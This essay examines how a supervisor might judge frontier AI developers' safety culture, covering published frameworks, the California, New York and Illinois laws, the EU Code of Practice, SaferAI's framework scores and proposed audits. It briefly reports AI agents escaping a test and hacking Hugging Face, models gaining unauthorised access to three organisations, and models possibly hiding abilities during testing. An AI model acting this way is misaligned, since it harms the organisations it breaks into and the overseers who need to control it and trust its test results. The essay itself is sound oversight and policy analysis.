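The supervisor starts with the developer's safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which describe the model abilities that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. The supervisor then reads the reports, often called system cards, that the developer publishes with each new model to describe the tests and their results. Finally, the supervisor reads internal test logs, release approvals, minutes, and requests for exceptions. These are the most useful material, because without them the supervisor can only compare the company's public statements with one another.

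Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A supervisor could check from the test results whether the model reached the threshold, and would also look at how hard the testers tried, because weak testing can make a capable model look harmless. The dates in the records would show whether the safeguards were in place before the release. But experts may disagree about whether the safeguards minimised the risk sufficiently. The supervisor can find out who made that judgement, on what evidence, and whether anybody objected, but can't tell from the commitment itself whether the judgement was right.

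A developer's published commitments work best as a standard when they are specific, such as a promise to run a named test before a named event. The vaguer the promise, the more the supervisor has to rely on the expert opinion that this standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

A difference between what a developer promised and what it did is also evidence about its culture, but the supervisor has to find out how it arose. The staff who released the model may never have read the framework. A manager may have known the rule and ignored it because of a deadline. Or the company may have interpreted an ambiguous promise in favour of release every time the question came up. An AI supervisor could ask what happened to the manager who released the model early and to the person who objected, just as a bank supervisor can ask what happened to a salesperson who broke lending limits.

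A clean record is weaker evidence, because a company can keep all its promises by making only easy ones. A company that breaks a promise, records the exception, tells its board and repairs the damage may also have a better safety culture than one that has never checked whether it keeps its promises.

### Three state laws

Three American states have made these promises enforceable. California acted first, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text of its law. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use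 of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

A large developer can be penalized under SB 53 for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The law exempts false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to comply with the framework, so a company that honestly believed it was keeping its promises could still be in breach. Kodama and Chen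 (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, therefore describe framework commitments as legally binding. They add that Californian employees who report a breach of their employer's published policy are legally protected from retaliation.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The smallest company the rule covers has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The fine is unlikely to deter anyone, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy might.

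The bigger weakness of California's law is that nobody routinely checks whether developers comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

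The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same ten topics, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment has already cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises New York's banks and insurers, and the office can write further rules on what developers must report. The Act does not require an audit.

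Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its law as the first in the United States to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, the auditor measures "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section sets procedural duties, such as publishing the framework and reviewing it every year, and also obliges the developer to comply with that framework. The auditor therefore checks the developer against both the statute's list of duties and the developer's own promises. The section does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer set its thresholds in the right place or whether its safeguards are strong enough. The Act does mention "generally accepted auditing standards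 and best practices", but these govern how the auditor works and do not define how safe a model should be.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover the senior people responsible for those controls and how much power the company gives them. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to examining culture. An auditor could report that managers routinely overruled the head of safety, for example, even if every document was in order.

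But the audit leaves out some of the best evidence. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections of the Act, so the auditor examines them only where they overlap with the framework or internal controls. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their notes. State officials receive a redacted copy of the report.

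| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework covers | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten |
| Routine outside check | None | None, though the office can require more reporting | Yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
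| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind these laws goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives a longer defence. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in bad policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies have much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own ways of managing risk and requires them to disclose what they find. Public bodies then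 verify the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

Like the supervision that Peter Wills recommends, this approach can begin before anybody knows the right rule.

In California, though, trust is far better developed than verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer's records. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, and that more should follow SB 53. They think how well the law works will depend partly on how detailed the frameworks are. Some of the people involved have since taken jobs at organizations with an interest in the outcome. One writer moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. These moves don't make the argument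 wrong, but people less closely involved will need to judge the Californian experiment.

Legislators may also want to know more than verification can establish. An audit can show that a company ran the tests it promised, but the public learns whether the model was dangerous only if those were the right tests.

### When the developer changes the promise

A developer that loosens its commitments can still show that it met them, just as a bank that raises its lending limit can show that every loan was within the limit. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In METR's survey two months earlier, Anthropic was one of eight companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development.

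The news site Semafor reported the change under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports in place of the old pledge. The argument for the change is the usual one against pausing alone, that less careful rivals would carry on.

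Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its account of the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics can argue that a pledge to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and that those reasons are strongest in a close race. On this view, Anthropic withdrew the promise in the circumstances it was meant for. The critics can add that Anthropic itself will judge whether its lead is significant.

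Both sides have a point, but comparing a developer's conduct with its own commitments cannot settle which is right. Before the rewrite, a supervisor who found Anthropic training a model without adequate safeguards could have called it a breach, while under the new version the same conduct might comply. SB 53 already applied, and it requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. However, it does not require that the justification be good or that the new version be as strict as the old one.

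### Promises that depend on rivals or on discretion

Before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a rival has already released a dangerous capability, a second release may add little danger, and a company that says so openly is at least being honest about when it will relax its safeguards. Mengesha credits the clause as conditional and transparent, but points out that it relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

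Suppose two developers both have such a clause. The first hears that the second is about to release a model without strong filters, so it weakens its own. The second sees this and does the same. Both have kept their commitments, but their models are less safe than either company planned. A supervisor who compared each company's conduct with its framework would find no violation. To check whether the clause applied, the supervisor would also need to know what the rival's model could do, which the first company may have only guessed.

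Discretionary wording causes a simpler problem, because a company that says it "may consider" delaying a release has made no commitment it could break. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. METR found that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which would normally make a policy easier to check, but they are of little use to a supervisor if the company need not apply them. Some vagueness is reasonable. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. An exact threshold may be false precision if nobody knows where the danger begins.

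### The penalty for promising much

Holding developers to their own commitments can penalize the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of testing before every release and completes six, while a competitor promises two weeks and completes two. The first has broken its framework and could be fined under all three state laws, while the second has complied after testing for a third as long. The first company might well respond by promising less the next year.

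METR found that four of the twelve frameworks had no conditions for halting development and three had none for halting deployment, so a supervisor could not fault those companies for ignoring limits they never set. Mengesha also argues that companies resist fixed triggers because triggers reduce their freedom to respond to competitors and their bargaining power with regulators. Legal liability gives them another reason to resist. Anthropic's rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the law may have contributed, but the reported reason was competition, and the timing alone does not show that the law played a part.

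### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is a change log in which a developer keeps every version of its framework public, marks each provision it has weakened, and explains why. SB 53 requires a justification for changes but not a comparison with the earlier version, so readers have to find what changed themselves. The law also gives developers 30 days to publish a change. As worded, it appears to let a developer change its framework, release a model under the new terms, and publish the change afterwards. A court might reject that reading, since the developer must also comply with the framework it has published. Legislators could remove the doubt by providing that weaker terms take effect only after publication.

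Requiring frameworks to include minimum content would help with vagueness and with the penalty on ambitious promises. The three state laws already list the topics that a framework must cover, but a developer can cover a topic and commit to very little. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by asking companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A rule like this sets the form of a promise but lets the company decide how strict it is, so experts who disagree about the right threshold can still support it. Supervisors who want to judge the strictness need another measure, such as the scores that the non-profit SaferAI gives to frameworks.

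A stricter rule would make developers get outside approval before weakening their frameworks. None of the three state laws requires this. The approver would need a standard for refusing, though, and if experts disagree about whether the old threshold was necessary, they will also disagree about whether the company may drop it. The approver could instead confirm only that the company had evidence for its stated reason, that it consulted its safety staff, and that no pending model depended on the change. That would catch careless or opportunistic revisions without requiring the approver to judge how much risk is acceptable.

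Mengesha proposes rewarding developers that promise more. Developers would file dated plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. Better plans could earn a developer government contracts or access to publicly funded computing power, and a developer could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Developers would then gain by being specific. The proposal still depends on someone judging which plans are good, and Mengesha gives that job to an independent technical panel.

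### Learning or drift

A developer that never revised its framework would be worrying, because researchers learn how to test models better and some early thresholds will turn out to measure the wrong thing. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Dropping a test because later work shows it gave a false alarm is learning, whereas lowering a standard because it has become inconvenient, and then finding a justification, is drift.

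A company will explain a changed commitment in much the same way whether it had a good reason or just found the commitment inconvenient, so a supervisor has to look at how the change came about, starting with the date. Moving a threshold before seeing a model's results is much less suspicious than moving it a week after the model crossed it. The supervisor can also ask what the company had learned between making the commitment and changing it. New test results are a good answer, but a quarterly sales target is not.

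Internal papers show who asked for the change. The change suggests learning if the safety team proposed it and can explain which danger the old rule failed to measure, and drift if the product team proposed it and the safety team's objections disappeared from the final memo. The supervisor should also check whether anything replaced the old rule, because a company that replaces a weak test with a better one is still guarding against the same danger.

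Whether a company's changes tend to tighten or relax its rules is also useful evidence. If the original rules were as likely to be too loose as too strict, honest revision should tighten some and relax others. The chance that five independent corrections would all relax the rules is then one in 32. The company might reply that its first framework was deliberately cautious, so most corrections would relax it. That is possible, but the company should then be able to point to statements from the time that described the framework as cautious.

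Anthropic's rewrite is hard to judge by these tests. The new condition concerns rivals, but a competitor's progress does not make an unsafe model safer, and competition was not new in 2026. Anthropic could answer that it had since learned that its pledge would not lead to a common rule, as it had hoped. If so, its records from before the change should include that hope, some discussion of what would count as disappointment, and the arguments of those who wanted to keep the pledge. A supervisor with access to the records could look for this evidence.

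### The invented case

Whether the developer that refused its safety team six more weeks broke a commitment depends on what its framework promised. If the framework required the company to complete those tests before release, the company broke its commitment, even though outside experts were evenly split. Management's recorded reasons would then be evidence about culture. A memo that acknowledged the promise and explained the exception to the board would be bad, but one that never mentioned the framework would suggest that none of the managers involved considered it binding. If the published report on the model also implied that testing was complete, the company might have made a misleading statement as well. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the supervisor would again have to rely on experts who disagree. If it said that management "may consider" a delay, the company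 kept its commitment, because management did consider one. And if the company rewrote the testing requirement during the dispute, it might have complied with the new text, but the supervisor would first need to ask when the change was made.

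## Judging against written codes and the practice of other industries

A developer that writes its own commitments can make them easy to meet, so a supervisor will want a standard that someone else wrote. Independent experts have drafted one for the European Union, and the non-profit SaferAI has adapted another from aviation, nuclear power and finance. A supervisor could also compare developers with one another, but even the best of them may be doing too little.

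### A code from outside the companies

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or people losing control of a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these obligations. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

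The Commission appointed independent experts with experience in industry, universities and government to lead the drafting. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code's part on systemic risk published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, opens with a statement by these experts. Over nine months and several drafts, they took comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other specialists, so the companies influenced the Code but did not write it.

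Signatories to the Code promise to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to use tests and risk estimates that are at least state of the art. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that the providers of these models themselves accept as best at the time.

Suppose most leading developers give outside testers two weeks with a new model, and a research group then publishes a method that finds dangerous abilities those testers usually miss. Two weeks of ordinary testing would still be best practice, but the new method might be the state of the art. A developer that did not use the method would need a good reason, such as being able to rule out the risk conclusively without it.

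This wording lets the requirement rise as researchers learn, without anyone amending the Code. It also gives some protection if all developers become less careful together. If they all halved their testing time, the shorter time could become best practice, but the published research on better methods would still exist.

Somebody has to decide where the forefront is. Two experts who disagree about whether a test is worth six weeks will probably also disagree about whether the state of the art includes it. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, would have to choose between them. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, and asked for a unit to do it. The AI Office has since done some of this work. In November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents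 and the automation of AI research to an advisory body, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually by defining tiers of model capability, and must explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss some of its capabilities, or users get around the safeguards. If a model fails the criteria, the developer cannot go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. If the model is already on the market, the developer may have to restrict or recall it.

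By the time a model goes on sale, the AI Office should have a report that justifies accepting the risks, lists the conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how the company decided to proceed. The Code allows a short delay if the company sends an interim report. The AI Office can therefore question the reasoning behind a threshold and check whether the company respected it.

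The Code also fixes some weaknesses of relying on a developer's own promises. Each new version of a framework must come with a changelog that explains what changed and why, whereas California's law requires developers to justify material changes but not to list them. At least once a year, the developer must review whether it followed its framework and record any departures and the reasons for them.

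However, because the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, a developer could set a threshold too high and write a plausible justification for it. The AI Office could reject the justification, but it would then need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and experts disagree about that.

### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the Code commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators. Several resemble the Financial Stability Board's guidance for banks.

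The first indicator is that leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff. A supervisor can read leaders' messages and ask staff what they remember of them. This is weak evidence, because a chief executive can praise the framework and then ignore it.

Staff should also be able to discuss and challenge decisions about risk. The Dutch central bank looks for this in minutes and board meetings, and a supervisor of AI developers could do the same. The Code doesn't specify how much challenge is enough, or what should happen when a challenge fails.

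Under the third indicator, the people who assess risks should be independent enough to give an unbiased view, and their incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking. A supervisor could check who decides their bonuses and whether those bonuses depend on release dates. A related part of the Code supports this check by describing a structure in which an executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for research or products.

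Under the Code, anonymous surveys should find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework. The results give the supervisor a number, but the Code sets no pass mark, and an average can hide discomfort among the staff whose concerns matter most. If 95 per cent of a company's 2,000 employees say they are comfortable, the other 100 could include most of the people who test models for danger.

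Staff should use the company's internal reporting channels, and the company should act on their reports. The number of reports is hard to interpret, since a low number may mean that staff have little to report or that they are afraid to report it. A supervisor would learn more by following a few reports from the first message to the final decision.

The sixth indicator is easy to check. The company should tell its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and make the policy readily available.

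The last indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. The Code's examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile working environment. The wording does not clearly cover someone who complains only to a manager, which is how most complaints begin.

These are examples, and a signatory does not have to show all seven. A company could hold the annual briefing, publish the policy and send a message from its chief executive, then argue that it has done enough. Evidence about incentives, reports and retaliation is more valuable because a company can't easily produce it just before an inspection.

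### The Commission's first use of its powers

The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI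 providers, adds that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, which the Code's drafters had recommended.

The most serious questions concern incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office questioned both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself.

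Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. For companies that signed the Code, that view is supported by its introductory principles, under which signatories should assess risks during development as well as after release.

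None of these reports mentions a decision on what "state of the art" or "a healthy risk culture" means. The incidents may not lead to one, because hacking an outside organisation is wrong under any standard. The Code would be much harder to apply to a release that half the experts would defend.

### Scoring what the documents contain

SaferAI has tried to measure how developers' frameworks compare with practice in older industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that combined practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

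For each criterion, a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 25 means it gives sparse details. A score of 50 means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 means it could hardly do better. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored risk governance, another scored the other three groups, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

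The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

| Group of criteria | Typical question | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Does the company look for dangers it has not yet thought of? | 16% | 47% |
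| Risk analysis and evaluation | Has it said how much risk it will accept? | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Has it specified its safeguards and how it will check them? | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Can anybody independent challenge a decision? | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The last column is useful to a supervisor because a company will have trouble calling a commitment impossible if a competitor has already made it. But making a commitment doesn't prove that the competitor keeps it. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider to be at the frontier. They suggest that such companies may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to deliver.

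Low scores do not always mean that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and accept that AI risk management is young. A company may also do more in private than it publishes. SaferAI chose the criteria and their weights, and it also helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index, in which a panel grades companies on a wider range of evidence, puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

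### xAI's culture score

This method's limits are clearest in its scores for culture. These scores come from three equally weighted criteria: the commitment leaders express, risk awareness in daily work, and whether staff can speak up safely.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 50, 50 and 75 per cent, which averages about 58. Anthropic scored 50, 50 and 90, which averages about 63. No other company did better than xAI. Part of its score came from saying that it takes safety and security seriously, and part from a promise to protect whistleblowers. It also got 50 per cent for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Such a survey could be useful, but it would reveal little about whether an engineer dares to delay a release.

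Culture counts for 10 per cent of risk governance, which counts for a quarter of the total, so culture makes up 2.5 per cent of a company's overall score. It contributes about 1.5 points of xAI's overall score of 16 per cent. Within risk governance, where xAI also scored 16 per cent, culture contributes almost 6 points, more than a third. A supervisor who looked only at the culture score would think that xAI was among the best, but culture is hardly noticeable in its overall score.

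In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the published report on a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Both worked for competitors, so a supervisor should not simply adopt their opinion, but anyone could see that the report was missing.

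The following month, xAI published a new version of its framework without the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 had already exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The new version also replaced several firm promises with statements about what the company "may" do. Stelling and colleagues lowered some of xAI's scores for this, so their method can detect weaker promises, but it can't detect broken ones because they deliberately scored only the frameworks.

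One missing report does not prove that xAI had a poor safety culture, but its culture score would have been the same if it had published an excellent report on time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good. A company can therefore get credit for setting thresholds too high to catch anything, or for hiring outside auditors who know too little.

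### How sure an auditor can be

To avoid judging companies only by their documents, someone has to examine them from the inside. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by the research institute AVERI, calls for outside auditors to check developers' claims using confidential material, including governance records, details of training and interviews with staff (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. They would assess governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, because these change slowly, and return after a major release or a serious incident.

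The main innovation of Brundage and colleagues is four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

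Suppose a developer claims that its safety team approved a release. A level 1 auditor might have to accept the company's summary of the approval. A level 2 auditor might read the team's messages and discover that it approved the release only after its manager threatened to replace the team. The higher level makes the facts more certain but does not determine whether the release was acceptable.

The auditor still needs a standard for that. Brundage and colleagues propose three: the company's own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. But a company can write weak policies, the EU's regulations leave the acceptable level of risk to the company, and best practice may be poor across the industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. That would help, but two competent auditors might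 then choose different ones.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Financial auditors have rules about how to conduct an audit, and separate accounting rules about what a company may count as revenue or profit. A new oversight body could supply the first set of rules for AI, but somebody would still have to write the equivalent of the accounting rules, and the experts who would write them disagree.

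Even so, better auditing would settle many disputes that are really about facts. An auditor could have established whether xAI had tested Grok 4 and kept the results private, or had not done the tests.

### Which practices carry over from other industries

Stelling and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of what AI developers can borrow from other industries. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent for risk governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis. They suggest the gap exists because banking, nuclear power and aviation developed good governance practices long ago, while perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure the risks of frontier AI.

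Governance practices from other industries carry over to AI companies because they depend on how people behave. A manager with a deadline has a reason to play down bad news, whether the product is a reactor or a language model. So it makes sense to separate the people who assess a risk from those who profit from taking it, have internal auditors check the work, and let staff report problems without fear. Few developers have adopted these practices in their published frameworks. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

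Banks had risk officers and committees before the 2008 crisis, but these did not prevent it. A supervisor can therefore be more confident in criticising a developer that has no independent challenge to its decisions than in praising one that has it on paper.

Other industries' practices for preventing theft also carry over fairly well, since AI developers face many of the same thieves. The EU's Code describes a typical attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer can test its defences by hiring people to attempt such an attack. Experts can agree on the result even if they disagree about whether the developer should also prepare for a hostile government.

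Numerical limits on risk are much harder to transfer to AI. Dam and aircraft engineers can base them on a long record of failures, but frontier AI has only a short record without a catastrophe, which is very little evidence of how likely one is.

Suppose developers have released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 30 safely would have been about 4 per cent (0.9 to the power of 30), so the record is good evidence that the risk was lower than that. But a clean record would have been 74 per cent likely if the risk had been 1 per cent per release, and 97 per cent likely if it had been 0.1 per cent. The record therefore does little to distinguish between those two risks, although one is ten times the other. Newer models are also more capable than older ones, so even a much longer record might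 be weak evidence about the next release.

Stelling and colleagues give further reasons why AI developers cannot simply learn from accidents as other industries did. Some harms might be irreversible or worldwide, and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. Unlike an aircraft part, a model might also hide its abilities during tests or get around the controls on its use. The paper's criteria still ask developers to state the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and no company did so. A supervisor could reasonably criticise a developer for this omission, but could not take the right level of risk from aviation.

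Incident reporting falls between these cases. Developers can adopt the procedure now, but the lessons will take years to accumulate. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten, and to explain the cause later. It also asks them to look for patterns in near misses. Signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report. The hacks in the summer of 2026 are the start of a record of incidents. A supervisor can learn from them about agents escaping from tests, but little about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

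### The refused delay under an outside standard

In the invented case, the developer released its model after refusing its safety team six more weeks of testing. If the developer had signed the Code, the supervisor would start with its report to the AI Office, which should explain why the company considered the risks acceptable and what safety margin it left in case its tests had missed something. If the report did not mention the unfinished tests, the company would have a serious problem, whichever experts were right about the model. If the report explained the gap and allowed for it, the supervisor would have to decide whether the allowance was large enough and whether the state of the art required the missing tests, and the experts would disagree again. On culture, the recorded refusal shows that management heard the challenge, so the supervisor would ask whether anyone's bonus depended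 on the release date and what happened afterwards to the people who had asked for the delay. An auditor with access to the company's messages could answer those questions with some confidence. SaferAI's method would not help, because the developer's framework would get the same score whether management had granted the six weeks or refused them.

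## Judging how a developer decides instead of what it decides

In the invented case, half of the experts would have released the model and half would have waited. But nearly all of them would probably think worse of a developer whose safety team was too afraid to ask for a delay. Given that agreement, a supervisor could examine how a company reached its decision without judging whether the decision was safe enough.

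Five questions cover most of what the supervisor would want to know:

- Do warnings reach the people who decide? The supervisor can pick a few alarms or complaints and follow each one upwards, noting where it stopped.
- Does the company record dissent and answer it? An objection in the minutes counts for little unless somebody with authority replied to its substance.
- Do managers give their reasons before they know the outcome? After a quiet release anyone can explain why the risk was small. A dated memo shows what managers believed when they might still have been wrong.
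- Do incidents change practice?
- Can staff speak without fear? The best evidence is what happened to the pay, duties and jobs of the people who spoke.

A company that wants to take large risks needs good information about them as much as a cautious company does, because its managers cannot weigh a danger that nobody has told them about. So people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree that a company handled a warning badly.

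Answers about how a developer decides also stay valid for longer than the results of technical tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of AI models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes who may make decisions and how concerns reach senior management. Audits of models go out of date fastest and need scarce specialists, whereas auditors already know how to examine governance.

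Documents alone aren't enough to judge how a developer decides. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He said auditors primarily need access to people. Interviews are central to the Dutch central bank's reviews for the same reason.

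### From Chernobyl to nine traits

The idea of judging how a developer decides, like the term "safety culture", comes from nuclear power. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term in their review of the Chernobyl accident. Their 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that give safety issues overriding priority, so that these issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

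That definition concerns the attention safety issues get and sets no limit on radiation or accident risk. But nobody can tell whether an issue got the attention it warranted without first judging how significant it is. Nuclear engineers can often make that judgment because they know how a cracked pipe affects a reactor, but AI experts often can't, as their disagreement over the unfinished tests shows.

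The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued a policy statement on safety culture in 2011. It asked leaders and staff to put safety ahead of competing goals, and listed nine traits of an organisation that does so. Most of these traits would also apply to AI companies. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether people who disagree about acceptable risk in AI could still agree on a finding.

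| Trait | What the NRC expects | Could a finding avoid the dispute over acceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do | Partly |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff find problems promptly and fix them in proportion to their significance | Partly, because somebody must rank the problems |
| Personal accountability | Everybody takes responsibility for safety | Mostly |
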